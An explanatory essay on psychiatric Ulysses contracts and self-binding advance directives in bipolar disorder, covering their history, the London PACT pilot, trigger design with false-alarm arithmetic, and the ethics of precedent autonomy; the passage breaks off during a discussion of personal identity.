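# Ulysses contracts and psychiatric advance directives that override later refusals

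## What a Ulysses contract is and why patients ask for one

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement people make to bind themselves against a refusal they expect to make later. In psychiatry, it is a written document in which someone with a recurring mental illness, while well, asks doctors to admit them to hospital or treat them in the next crisis, even if they refuse at the time. Ethicists and lawyers have argued about these documents since around 1980, and a few legal systems now give them some force. The difficulty is that the person gives conflicting instructions at different times, and the doctors can follow only one of them.

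The problem can arise even without a Ulysses contract. *Can a Subject Consent to a 'Ulysses Contract'?* (1982), by Morton Winston, Sally Winston, Paul Appelbaum and Nancy Rhoden, discusses the case of J.S., a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia. It appeared in the *Hastings Center Report*, an American bioethics journal; the facts here follow the summary in Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014). J.S. took Prolixin, an antipsychotic that relieved his psychosis but gave him tardive dyskinesia, a progressive disorder that made his legs, arms and tongue move uncontrollably. His therapist heard of an experimental programme that might reduce the side effect, and J.S. signed the consent forms. The programme required him to stop all medication first. Off Prolixin, he became psychotic again and refused the experimental drug. The research unit's legal counsel ruled that the refusal stood despite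 his earlier consent, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

Counsel's decision is easy to defend, since research subjects can ordinarily leave a study at any time and nobody knew whether the drug would work. But a second chance on the same terms would probably have ended the same way, because the first step of the study took away J.S.'s willingness to continue. He needed a way to tell the researchers in advance to discount his refusal, and none existed.

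The name "Ulysses contract" comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he wants to hear it. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him until the ship is past. In the verse translation quoted in Synapsis' *Ulysses Contracts and the "Authentic Self"* (2023), he tells them to add more bonds "if freedom I demand". When he hears the song, he begs for release, and the crew keeps him tied.

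Ryan Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) defends modern Ulysses contracts but finds differences from Homer's story that need further justification. One is that Odysseus commands his crew, whereas a patient has no authority over the hospital or the courts that would have to authorise the use of force. Another is that the Sirens are a known danger, while the harm from a patient's next episode is a prediction, though sometimes a very well-informed one.

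### Refusal in mania and the timing of commitment

Most of the discussion concerns bipolar disorder, formerly called manic depression. Weeks or months of mania or depression alternate with long periods in which many people think and act as they always have. Mania usually builds gradually. It brings relentless energy, elation, little need for sleep, and a loss of inhibition and doubt. It often causes paranoia or delusions as well.

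Tania Gergel and Gareth Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, build their argument around one patient, P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When well, he keeps in close touch with his two grown-up children and pursues an interest in music. When manic, he has let in strangers who robbed him, and he has gone out to confront crack dealers. After one episode his flat was empty, without even a bed, and his car was gone.

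Someone with that history refuses treatment partly because mania can feel wonderful and partly because it tends to remove the awareness of being ill. P says that in an episode "everybody else is making a wrong diagnosis". Gergel and Owen distinguish this loss of awareness from the confusion common among patients on general medical wards, which usually impairs memory and reasoning. A manic patient may reason fluently and still be unable to apply what he knows about the illness to himself. They cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had an impaired ability to decide about treatment. The figure covers only people already ill enough to be admitted, so it does not show how many would have failed the same assessment in the first days of an episode, which is when P wants somebody to act.

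Ordinary commitment law, which lets doctors and courts detain a person for psychiatric care, is poorly suited to acting that early. Its usual test is a serious risk of harm to the person or to others. Someone can lose a job, a marriage and a home by insulting colleagues, propositioning the neighbours and emptying the bank account, and still not meet that test. Coleman (2024) notes in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment* that some American statutes use a different standard for people who cannot or will not care for themselves, and that Indiana's covers a person in danger of coming to harm through an obvious deterioration of judgment. But in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compared studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and found that people who show only early warning signs typically do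 not yet meet the criteria.

P falls into this gap. His family recognise the start of an episode and often report it to his clinical team, but he resists treatment and appears to be in control, and the team usually judges him to be below the threshold for compulsion. He believes that compulsion, when it happens, comes too late. For three years he has repeatedly asked doctors to detain him at the beginning of an episode, "even if I seem to still have some control". He asks for this even though he has been through compulsory treatment before and says that he hates it.

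Others want the same thing for similar reasons. In a German interview study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), one person recalled colleagues trying to arrange a legal guardian who could have had the person committed during a manic episode. The attempt failed. The person "really destroyed a lot of things" and afterwards often wished the colleagues had succeeded. Several interviewees hoped above all to avoid the shame and guilt of realizing what they had done.

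The largest collection of such reasons comes from a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 719 of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it (77%) favoured such directives. Of the 565 whose written reasons the team could use, 463 were in favour, and 411 of them said that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. Of the 65 opponents, 26 said that their thinking when unwell is valid.

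I would not lean hard on the 77%.

The 77% figure deserves caution. Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list responded, including carers. Respondents first read that some people think a "self-binding statement" is a good idea, and were then asked whether a care plan should be respected despite later disagreement. The question didn't mention detention or forced medication. The written reasons are better evidence, and about a third of the people who gave them had been detained.

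### The terms

P's request is a **self-binding directive**, the psychiatric form of a Ulysses contract. In it, a patient asks in advance for involuntary admission or treatment to go ahead even if they refuse it in a crisis. Kay Jamison, an American professor of psychiatry who has bipolar disorder, wrote something similar after surviving a lithium overdose. She asked to be admitted to hospital and given electroconvulsive therapy if she reached that state again, even if she was unwilling.

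Self-binding directives are one kind of **psychiatric advance directive**, a document stating in advance what mental health care a person wants or refuses. Most of these documents do not bind the person who wrote them. For example, a woman might write that she prefers one hospital to another and wants no haloperidol because it once made her rigid, and she can still change her mind on the ward. A **joint crisis plan** is agreed on by the patient and treatment team, and does not include the patient's consent to force. A relative in the study by Potthoff and colleagues said that with such a plan, a patient who feels trouble coming can check himself in for a few days, because he trusts the clinic to know which drugs he will not take.

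The **trigger** is the set of signs or conditions named in the directive that puts it into effect. P's include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. **Revocation** is the person's cancellation of the directive, as when P phones his psychiatrist two weeks into an episode and declares the document void. The central legal question is whether he may do that during a crisis. Many proposals make the answer depend on his **decision-making capacity**, which is the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a specific treatment and to express a choice about it. A man in mania who correctly explains what lithium does, but says none of it concerns him because he has never been healthier, understands the treatment but doesn't appreciate that it applies to him.

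A **capacity-sensitive directive** overrides only refusals made without decision-making capacity, while a **capacity-insensitive directive** also overrides refusals made with it. If the listed signs appear and P refuses admission, but a psychiatrist finds that he can still decide for himself, he stays at home under a capacity-sensitive directive and goes to hospital under a capacity-insensitive one. His own wording, "even if I seem to still have some control", could support either reading. Gergel and Owen choose the capacity-sensitive form and use the signs P listed when well as evidence in the assessment, which helps the assessor recognise a loss of capacity that a stranger might miss.

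Many writers use "Ulysses contract" in the stronger sense. Spellecy's later article, *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003), describes it as a way to override the present request of a legally competent patient, and says this is why it has been accused of paternalism from the start. Bielby's *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* focuses on the same form, which it calls "competence-insensitive". Some of the disagreement about Ulysses contracts therefore arises because people have different documents in mind.

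J.S.'s case illustrates most of the remaining terms. His **earlier wish**, what he asked for when he signed, was to enter the programme, and his **present wish**, what he said in the crisis, was to refuse the drug. Counsel protected his **negative liberty**, the freedom from interference with what one wants to do at that moment, and nobody gave him the drug while he was refusing it. He never had occasion for **retrospective endorsement**, a person's approval, after recovery, of having been treated against their refusal. If the unit had treated him anyway and he had thanked the staff after recovering, that would have been an example. His plea for another chance is weaker evidence, because it shows that he regretted missing the drug but not how he would have felt about being forced to take it.

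**Precedent autonomy** is the view that a person's earlier competent decision keeps its authority after competence is lost. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the idea prominent. A simple example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and later arrives at a hospital unconscious, so the doctors have only that one wish to consider. A self-binding directive is harder to justify this way because P, when manic, is awake and arguing against treatment.

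### Wanting fewer options

The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that people whose preferences will change may do better with fewer options, because they may later abandon the plan that is best by their present preferences. If their preferences were stable and they chose well, extra options should do no harm, because they could ignore the ones they did not want. Suppose a woman now prefers her savings to a month of wild spending, but knows that she will prefer the spending during an episode. If both options stay open, she will spend. By her present preferences, she does better if somebody takes away the spending option now, and it is worth giving something up to have that done. Thomas Schelling, another economist, later collected everyday examples of the same strategy, such as smokers who ask their friends to refuse them a cigarette.

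Closing off an option helps only if the later choice would come from a change of preference and not from a better reason. Someone might refuse a drug because they have learned of a serious new side effect, and a rigid commitment would stop them from acting on that information. Gergel and Owen's model allows for this by letting new clinical information change the treatment.

Gergel and Owen also object to some of the usual illustrations of self-binding, such as savings accounts that penalise early withdrawal, or the philosopher Jon Elster's academic who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. The saver and the academic feel the temptation and the wish to resist it at the same time, so a penalty or a disapproving look can be enough to stop them. Gergel and Owen think that mania is more like the Sirens' song, because it leaves the person unable to use their ordinary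 values as a reason for holding back. If they are right, a fine for refusing treatment would do little for P, and only other people acting against his refusal would help. That makes his request easier to understand but also more dangerous to grant, because it means using force.

### Protection from psychosis and protection from psychiatry

In the same year as the J.S. article, Thomas Szasz, an American psychiatrist who held that his profession rested on coercion, proposed a document with nearly the opposite purpose. In *The psychiatric will*, Szasz (1982) presented it as a way to protect people from psychiatry as well as from "psychosis", and he repeated the case for general readers in Reason's *Psychiatric Self-Defense*. His models were the living will, in which a person refuses life-sustaining treatment in advance, and the Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood. A competent adult would sign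 a psychiatric will prohibiting confinement and forced treatment, and doctors would have to respect it if they later judged the signer insane.

In a 1987 passage that Bielby quotes, the legal scholar Audrey Macklin wrote that a person who makes a Ulysses contract "seeks protection from psychosis", while someone who makes a psychiatric will "seeks protection from psychiatry".

The slogan correctly describes what the two groups fear, and Szasz used almost the same contrast himself, but the documents are closer in form than it suggests. Szasz also described a stronger version of his will, which he preferred in theory, under which nobody could be coerced unless they had signed a document in advance permitting it. P could sign such a document, and Szasz accepted this consequence. He allowed that a person might authorise forced admission while forbidding drugs, or the reverse. He called the result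 temporary "enslavement", but thought that opponents of coercion had no grounds to complain if a competent person chose it.

So Szasz would let P bind himself, but would forbid doctors to detain anyone who had not done so. Most supporters of self-binding directives want to add them to ordinary commitment law, which would still apply to everyone else. Doctors can honour a refusal by withholding treatment, but to honour P's request they must detain a man who is telling them to stop, and they need legal authority to do that.

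### From proposal to statute

Ulysses contracts have no clear starting date. Mary Ellen Redfield, an American former psychiatric patient, published a draft of an advance directive in 1964. Gergel and colleagues date the promotion of self-binding directives to the 1970s, but Gergel and Owen place the first discussions in the early 1980s, when the academic literature certainly took off. In 1982, Timothy Howell, Ronald Diamond and Daniel Wikler asked whether there was a case for "voluntary commitment". *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) reports that they answered the charge of paternalism by arguing that a doctor who refuses to make such an arrangement with a patient who wants one is the one interfering with the patient's liberty. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert were defending advance arrangements for recurrent mania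 at about the same time.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, answered in 1982 with a long analysis in a Harvard law journal, and wrote about the subject again in the *Hastings Center Report* two years later. The legal problem she and Macklin identified was that patients would be giving consent they could not later withdraw. Many areas of law are reluctant to rank a person's earlier statements above their current ones. Doctors also worried that they might be liable whether they enforced the document or ignored it. The idea remained marginal for some years. *The Freedom to be Psychotic* (Haber, 1987) still listed the Ulysses contract among "recent and rather novel proposals".

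Legislators acted first on psychiatric advance directives, which are milder than Ulysses contracts. American states began to pass laws on them in the 1990s, and by the late 2000s about half had one. Lundahl and colleagues suspect that the legal hazards are one reason these directives became advisory in the United States, where doctors can still override them in an emergency.

The Netherlands went further, under pressure from patients. A liberal reform of 1994 had tied compulsory admission to immediate risk. Gergel and Owen report that Dutch service-user organisations wanted to keep a right to compulsory treatment at a lower threshold for people who had asked for it. A provision for self-binding directives took effect in 2008, and van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that it was updated in 2020. *Ulysses contracts in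 psychiatry*, a Dutch article, lists ten basic requirements for such a document and states that, unlike ordinary commitment, it is meant to hold even where the legal criterion of dangerousness is not met.

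## How a self-binding directive is written and what sets it off

P has told his doctors to detain him at the start of an episode. A crisis doctor who has never met him also needs to know whether he was well when he asked, which signs he had in mind, and what treatment he agreed to and for how long. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, the Dutch article with the ten requirements, describes self-binding as treatment planning done in advance, in which the patient sets the conditions under which he agrees to be admitted. A London form gives an example of how such a plan is written.

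The Crisis PACk (Crisis Preferences for Admission, treatment and Care) is a general crisis plan with an option to self-bind. Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2022), in *Preparing for Mental Health Act reform*, piloted it with people in south-east London who have bipolar disorder. They adapted it from the PACT, which Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2020), in *The PACT advance decision-making template*, developed with 94 patients, relatives, clinicians and lawyers. The PACT was originally called a "self-binding directive", but the researchers changed the name after every focus group found it misleading. One psychiatrist thought that "binding" implied some penalty for breaking the agreement.

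English law does not enforce this kind of request. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, must still agree that detention is necessary and lawful, and they can use the Crisis PACk as evidence. A new Mental Health Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. According to King's College London's *Advance Choice Documents Implementation (ACDI)*, clinicians must now take documents like this one into account but need not follow them.

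### Who may write one, and when

Gergel and Owen would let someone sign a self-binding directive if they have the capacity to evaluate their future treatment, choose freely, and ask for something a clinician recommends based on earlier episodes. The last condition rules out most people who have been ill only once, because nobody yet knows what their episodes look like. The London pilot accepted only people whom doctors had detained at least once. Its participants also thought that a person would be ready to write a directive only after accepting the diagnosis and going through a crisis.

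It is hard to choose when to write a self-binding directive. One patient in the PACT focus groups thought the best time was immediately after a big crisis, while another preferred to wait until they felt well. The pilot team found that people on hospital wards were usually still too ill. Mood matters as well as capacity. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who still had basic capacity when she met her psychiatrist to finish her document, but whose low mood made it hard for her to imagine recovering. The team postponed the meeting.

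There was some dispute in the pilot about how closely to check capacity at signing. The working group did not want to stop people who lacked capacity from recording their wishes. It also knew that someone's capacity on a particular day is hard to establish long afterwards, and that doubts about it could undermine the whole document. It settled on an optional section in which a professional states whether they have any reason to doubt the person's capacity to make the document. In practice, psychiatrists confirmed capacity 13 times, the same as the number of completed documents.

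That question is probably enough for a list of ward preferences. It looks like too weak a test for a request to be detained against one's will, because a crisis team will later rely on the signature to override what the person is telling them. A better record would show that the person could explain in their own words what detention involves and why they want it anyway. Gergel and Owen add that signatories must understand that they can revise or revoke the directive whenever they have capacity.

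### Drafting it

The pilot began with seven steps and ended with three, which the team called draft, discuss and disseminate. The patient first goes through the form with a supporter from outside the treating team, who reads out the prompts, types the answers word for word if the patient wants this, and gives no clinical advice. Drafting took 38 minutes on average. The patient then discusses the draft with one of their clinicians and usually a relative or friend, which took another 78 minutes. Finally, somebody sends copies to the places where a crisis team might look.

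The team offered the form to 36 people, of whom 23 accepted, 17 drafted a document and 13 finished one. Participants rarely consulted the long version of the written guidance, and Stephenson and colleagues concluded that people who had only the educational materials would be unlikely to finish. Several professionals worried beforehand about the time it would take, but most of them later thought it had been worth it.

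A patient can write an advance refusal of treatment alone, but in Gergel and Owen's model, a self-binding directive also requires a clinician who knows the patient's history to recommend the treatment. They see this as an advantage, since the consent then rests on the patient's own experience of both the illness and the treatment. But it requires clinicians to spend time with patients who are well, and these patients usually get the least clinical time.

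### What it contains

Here is a directive by an invented patient, Ruth, a teacher who has had four manic episodes. Its parts come from the two London forms and Gergel and Owen's model.

| Part | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | Under four hours' sleep for three nights; over £300 spent in a day; calls to old colleagues after midnight; five others. Any two in one week count. |
| First response | Offer me more of my usual medication and daily home visits. If I refuse, assess my capacity that day. |
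| How I think without capacity | I can recite my diagnosis, but I say it was a misunderstanding. I say tablets are for timid people. |
| Harms to prevent | Losing my job. Frightening my children. |
| Treatment I accept | Admission, quetiapine, and clonazepam for sleep. |
| Treatment I refuse | Olanzapine. I gained 11 kg on it and stopped taking it. |
| Duration | Three weeks at most. I am better when I sleep six hours a night and can explain why I wrote this. |
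| People | Call my sister, even if I say she is poisoning me. Do not call my former husband. |
| Review | Every March, and after any admission. |

The warning signs have to be personal. One patient in the PACT focus groups listed drinking, smoking, junk food, lost sleep and quarrels, and pointed out that normal people do all of these things. A stranger would not recognize them as warning signs, but in this patient they lead within a day or two to running naked through the streets singing the Marseillaise.

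Participants in the pilot kept returning to when they should go into hospital, and the team added a section on it. The harm that matters and the right response differ from person to person. A professional in the focus groups described a man whose directive said that once he had spent a certain sum within a certain time, his bank card should go to his mother. This is a good trigger because anyone can check it against a bank statement, and it protects him from one specific harm without admitting him to hospital.

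The PACT records the patient's requests separately from what the patient and clinician have agreed, and both can give their reasons. This partly answers a criticism in National Elf Service's *PACT advance decision-making template* that a negotiated compromise is a poor guide to what a person wants. The same review criticises the form for not showing which answers are legally binding, although most advance refusals bind doctors and requests do not. Ruth could reasonably conclude from the form that her request for admission has the same force as her refusal of olanzapine.

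Gergel and Owen would let patients state in the directive how long compulsory treatment should last, what to try if the first treatment fails, and which behaviour should end it. These entries would influence the clinician and the tribunal but not bind them, so the directive would have more effect on Ruth's admission than on her discharge. Tribunals or courts would still supervise her detention, but someone who consents to force in advance has good reason to want the end date to carry as much weight as the trigger.

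The resulting document is long, and a crisis team may have only ten minutes. The PACT team kept the long version because working through it can help the patient, but added a summary page at the end and an access plan listing who holds a copy. In the case that Stephenson and colleagues report, the team put the document in the patient's electronic record with an alert that staff must read it, and sent copies to her family doctor, a London-wide store of advance documents and trusted relatives. Only two of the 13 or more professionals who dealt with her next crisis used it to plan treatment. In an illustration from King's College London, a man's partner alerts a crisis team that has never met him, and the team finds his document helpful. A relative who knows that the document exists may be more useful than an alert in the record.

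### Choosing the trigger

The difficult part is deciding how early the directive should take effect. If Ruth sets the threshold low, she gets help while she still has her job, but she may get it when she can still decide for herself, or when nothing is wrong. If she sets it at delusions and a week without sleep, few people will doubt that she has lost capacity. By then she may well meet the ordinary criteria for detention, and the directive adds little except her choice of drugs.

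Gergel and Owen discuss a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglect of personal care, and a "basic rejecting attitude". Unusual spending on Christmas guests and presents could therefore meet the threshold. As Gergel and Owen read this model, she could be detained without anyone assessing whether she had lost capacity.

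Requiring more signs reduces false alarms, but the directive then misses more weeks of early mania. Suppose that each of eight signs appears by chance in one ordinary week in twenty, independently of the others. Two or more will appear together in about 6% of ordinary weeks, and three or more in fewer than 1%. If each sign appears in half of the weeks of early mania, a directive that requires two signs catches about 96% of those weeks, and one that requires three catches about 86%. Real signs are not independent, as the Christmas example shows, so the stricter rule would remove fewer false alarms than this suggests.

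Gergel and Owen propose that the signs alone should never authorise force. When they appear, the team offers the treatment named in the directive. If the patient refuses it, or agrees and then doesn't take it, the team immediately assesses the patient's decision-making capacity. Detention follows only if the assessor finds that the patient has lost capacity.

A standard assessment could easily miss the loss of capacity at this stage because it relies heavily on what the person says that day. Someone in early mania may explain consistently and articulately why they don't need treatment. A relative in the PACT focus groups said the family had to draw out the psychotic talk in front of professionals, because otherwise the patient could easily hide it. The personalised capacity assessment is meant to help. While well, the person describes how they think, speak and behave once they can no longer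 make decisions about treatment. The assessor can then compare the patient's current state with that description, and ask whether today's views fit the values the person has held for years.

Another patient in the focus groups gave an example of what such an account could include. Early in a crisis, this patient is fairly content to take olanzapine. Later, the patient reads in the leaflet that the side effects include sudden unexplained death, and by then also believes that other people do not have the patient's best interests at heart. The refusal alone would sound like a sensible worry about a drug, but an assessor who had read the account would know to ask about the suspicion as well.

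Entries like this are more useful for judging capacity than lists of behaviour. Spending and sleeplessness suggest that an episode is starting, but they do not show that someone has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Ruth's remark that her diagnosis was a misunderstanding comes closer to showing this, because it concerns whether she can apply what she knows about the illness to herself.

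### How many alarms would be false

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the capacity assessment. If 50 of 1,000 weeks of Ruth's life (about nineteen years) fall in early mania, and her signs appear in 90% of those weeks and by coincidence in 5% of the other 950, the signs give 45 true alarms and about 48 false ones. About half of the alarms are false because Ruth has so many more ordinary weeks than manic ones.

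If someone assesses her capacity after every alarm and reaches the right answer 90% of the time, whether she is manic or well, about 41 of the true alarms and 5 of the false ones would lead to detention. Roughly nine detentions in ten would then fall in weeks of mania. Nine or ten of the 50 manic weeks would pass without detention, about half because the signs did not appear and the rest because the assessor wrongly found that she had capacity.

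This works only if the assessor's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the signs. Suppose Ruth is well but has fallen in love, and she is sleeping three hours a night and spending £400 a day on a holiday. This triggers a false alarm. The assessor reads in her directive that she sleeps little and spends a lot when she lacks capacity, and sees her doing both. If this leads the assessor to confirm half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, about 24 of the 48 lead to detention instead of about 5, and more than a third of all detentions are mistakes. If the assessor merely ticks off the same list of signs, all 48 lead to detention, and Ruth is wrongly detained two or three times a year, with a capacity assessment on file each time.

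Gergel and Owen build some of this dependence into their model by requiring assessors to use the behaviours listed in the directive. They defend the objectivity of capacity assessment by citing evidence that assessors who use a structured method, in settings where mania is common, agree closely with each other. But two assessors who rely on the same directive can agree and both be wrong. The evidence also comes from a study of psychiatric inpatients, whose capacity is generally easier to judge than that of someone in the first days of an episode.

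The overlap is still useful, because without the patient's account the assessor may miss the loss of capacity. A sensible compromise would be for the assessor to use the directive to decide what to ask, and to base the finding on the answers. The assessor could ask Ruth why she is refusing, what she thinks will happen without treatment, why she wrote the directive, and what has changed since. A woman in love can probably answer these questions well, and her answers would give the assessor evidence that the signs did not.

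People in the German interviews by Potthoff and colleagues proposed more checks. They wanted the treating psychiatrist and an independent one to assess capacity, and two professionals and someone close to the patient to confirm the warning signs. The independent psychiatrist helps most by talking to the patient before reading the directive. Requiring three people to confirm the signs also guards against a danger one professional described, in which a relative produces the directive during a family quarrel and says it is time to use it. Relatives should be able to request an assessment but not decide its result.

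The calculation also generously assumes that Ruth lacks capacity in every week of early mania. Suppose she can still decide for herself in 15 of the 45 weeks when the signs correctly raise an alarm. An assessor who is right 90% of the time will detain her in 27 of the 30 weeks when she lacks capacity, and leave her at home in 13 or 14 of the 15 weeks when she has it. Leaving her at home is the correct decision under a capacity-sensitive directive, but she may still lose her job that week. The personalised assessment makes it easier to notice when capacity has gone, so it allows earlier treatment than an assessment by a stranger who doesn't know the patient's history. It cannot help in the weeks before capacity goes, which may include some of the weeks when P wants doctors to act.

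### Pressure at the signing

One objection is that the patient may not have chosen freely. A psychiatrist in the PACT focus groups had heard relatives tell patients that they would not see their children if they became unwell again. A care coordinator described a document that a patient had drawn up with their mother, with whom they had a complicated relationship, and nobody could tell whose preferences it recorded. Clinicians can exert pressure without making threats, because patients know that the clinician may one day help to detain them.

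Gergel and Owen accept the risk but think it is a poor reason to refuse directives altogether. Patients already face compulsory treatment under risk-based laws, with little say in how it happens, and a directive gives them at least some influence. Gergel and Owen would keep the clinician central to the drafting and give relatives no formal role in it. Relatives may apply pressure of their own and lack clinical knowledge, and a manic patient may turn against the relative who has to enforce the document.

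The comparison with existing law is fair for someone like P, whom doctors will probably detain again whatever he signs. It is less convincing for a patient who was detained once, ten years ago, and whose directive would make a second detention more likely. Gergel and Owen also say that the idea should come mainly from the patient. In the pilot, professionals identified 32 of the 36 people who received an offer, and the other four identified themselves. Stephenson and colleagues recommend repeated offers, because few people would otherwise know that they could write such a document. That is a good reason to offer crisis plans to everyone, but it would be safer for clinicians to explain that the self-binding part exists and then wait for the patient to ask for it.

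The independent supporter is the pilot's main protection. The patient works out what they want in a private session before any clinician or relative sees the draft. Participants of all kinds preferred the supporter to come from outside the treating team, and one patient said that some people do not trust their care coordinators, or services in general. Participants also said that Black patients were more likely to have experienced discrimination and trauma in treatment and had less trust in services, which made these documents more important for them and harder to write. Even with an independent supporter, one of the four people who drafted a document but did not finish it did not want health professionals involved at all.

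No one has measured how often pressure shapes these documents, and the pilot was too small to do so. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) review 50 articles on the ethics of these directives and call for trials with safeguards for informed consent, capacity assessment, drafting support and independent review. The supporter could also have a short conversation alone with the patient some weeks after signing, to ask whether they still want the self-binding part. A patient who signed to placate a relative could then quietly withdraw while nobody doubts their capacity.

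### Crises that nobody foresaw

Even someone who chooses freely and carefully has to imagine the crisis they are planning for. A researcher in the focus group run by Potthoff and colleagues pictured a doctor who reads the directive and thinks "that's how it was last time, but this time everything is different". For instance, abnormal liver values might make the chosen drug unsafe. The group also feared that a doctor might treat the directive as permission and give the listed drug without considering whether it is still the right one.

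Medical surprises are the easier kind to deal with, because Gergel and Owen's model lets new clinical information change the treatment. A doctor who withholds quetiapine from Ruth because of a blood test is acting within her directive. Recurrent bipolar disorder also suits advance planning better than most illnesses do, because someone who has had four episodes is predicting a fifth of a similar kind.

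Changes in the patient's life are harder to handle, because the exception for clinical information does not cover them. Suppose Ruth has left teaching since she signed, so she no longer has the job she wanted to protect, or her sister, whom the crisis team is supposed to call, has died. Ruth can revise the document herself if she has capacity, but if she has lost it, the team has to work out whether the change would have mattered to her. The PACT has space for reasons next to the requests to help with this. If Ruth wrote "Admit me early so that I keep my job", a doctor would know what to reconsider once the job had gone.

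A review date is the other safeguard. A care coordinator in the focus groups imagined a patient on a ward after a relapse, remembering that he had meant to change part of the form but never did. Reviews take clinical time, and if directives lapsed without one, people would lose their protection when a clinic cancelled an appointment. A missed review might instead prompt the team to check more carefully whether Ruth's reasons still hold and to ask her sister what has changed since March.

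## Reasons for and against giving the earlier wish authority

A crisis team that asks Ruth's sister what has changed since March is already giving Ruth's reasons in March more weight than her refusal now, and that choice needs a defence. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay based on an inaugural lecture at Oxford, Pelc (2026) puts the problem as a question for graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Homer's sailors followed their captain's order with wax in their ears, but a psychiatrist with a written directive can hear everything the patient says.

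Stephenson and colleagues published the widest review of these arguments in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2023. Of the 50 articles they reviewed, 38 discussed the claim that self-binding directives promote the patient's autonomy, the most common reason in favour, and 26 discussed the claim that they diminish it, the most common reason against. At least 14 articles therefore discussed both. The team recorded every reason an article discussed, whether or not its author accepted it, so the figures show which reasons receive attention but give little indication of which position most writers hold.

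### Two meanings of autonomy

The reviewers suggest that one document can both promote and diminish autonomy because the two sides mean different things by the word. Some writers call people autonomous when they act on their highest-order desires, their judgments about what is best, or their long-term plans. Others use the word in the everyday sense of negative liberty, or freedom from interference. A nurse who keeps Ruth on the ward while she asks to leave reduces her negative liberty, but if Ruth's long-term aim is to keep teaching and not to frighten her children, the nurse is also helping her achieve it.

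This clears up the apparent contradiction, but the nurse still has to decide whether to unlock the door. The reviewers leave the choice to the patient, advising anyone considering a directive to ask which kind of autonomy matters more to them. That is sensible advice for Ruth in March, but it can't settle whether her answer should stand during an episode in June, when she may care only about getting out. Letting the March answer decide already gives the earlier wish authority, so defenders of these directives need a reason that doesn't depend on what she prefers at either time.

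### Precedent autonomy

Dworkin gives the most direct argument for following the earlier wish. He holds that people have a right to run their own lives, which includes deciding what will happen when they cannot decide for themselves. Someone who has lost the ability to decide does not exercise this right by asking for something, however clearly they ask. Their last competent decision therefore stands until they can make another.

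Giving the earlier wish authority seems easy when a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood is now unconscious. In Dworkin's harder example, which Gergel and Owen recount, a Witness refuses blood in advance, then pleads for a transfusion while deranged. Dworkin holds that doctors must follow the earlier refusal. Most people find that hard to accept, and P's case has the same structure. But some of the discomfort is probably about death more than the authority of earlier decisions. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, reports that when he described someone who strongly wants to live at one time and to die at another, people usually sided with the wish to live. By contrast, if doctors detain P by mistake, he loses some weeks and can complain afterwards.

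Dworkin also explained why a past decision should matter to someone who no longer cares about it. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasure and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern having a life that is good as a whole. P may enjoy the early weeks of mania, so his experiential interests may favour leaving him alone. His critical interests include being a father his children can rely on, and these interests don't disappear when he stops thinking about them. In 1993 the philosopher Dan Brock proposed using advance directives to treat mentally ill people who are incompetent. Stephenson and colleagues list his proposal among three articles that justify coercion on the basis of the patient's earlier competent request.

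A serious objection is that consent to have something done to one's body ordinarily has to last while it is being done. A patient who agrees on Monday to an injection on Friday can still refuse on Friday, and the nurse may not use Monday's agreement to override him. A few of the reviewed articles make this point by calling the consent in a directive invalid or expired. Unlike Dworkin's Witness, who only asks doctors not to intervene, P asks them to do something to his body.

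Withdrawing consent seems to take the same ability as giving it, so if P cannot decide about treatment, his "no" doesn't cancel his earlier "yes". But an incapable person's protest still matters. Few doctors would hold down a frightened patient for a cosmetic operation that he had requested when competent. Precedent autonomy can remove the objection that nobody consented, but doctors also need a harm serious enough to justify using force, and P's directive names such a harm.

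### Whether it is the same person

Dworkin's argument assumes that one person both signs and refuses, since nobody can sign away somebody else's freedom. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case that challenges this assumption. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self, not her husband. For Parfit, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, through such things as memories, intentions and character, and this connection comes in degrees.

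Similarly, Gergel and Owen report that P and his relatives regard him as "himself" when he is well and a "different person" when he is manic. If that were literally true, P's directive would be an instruction to detain someone else.

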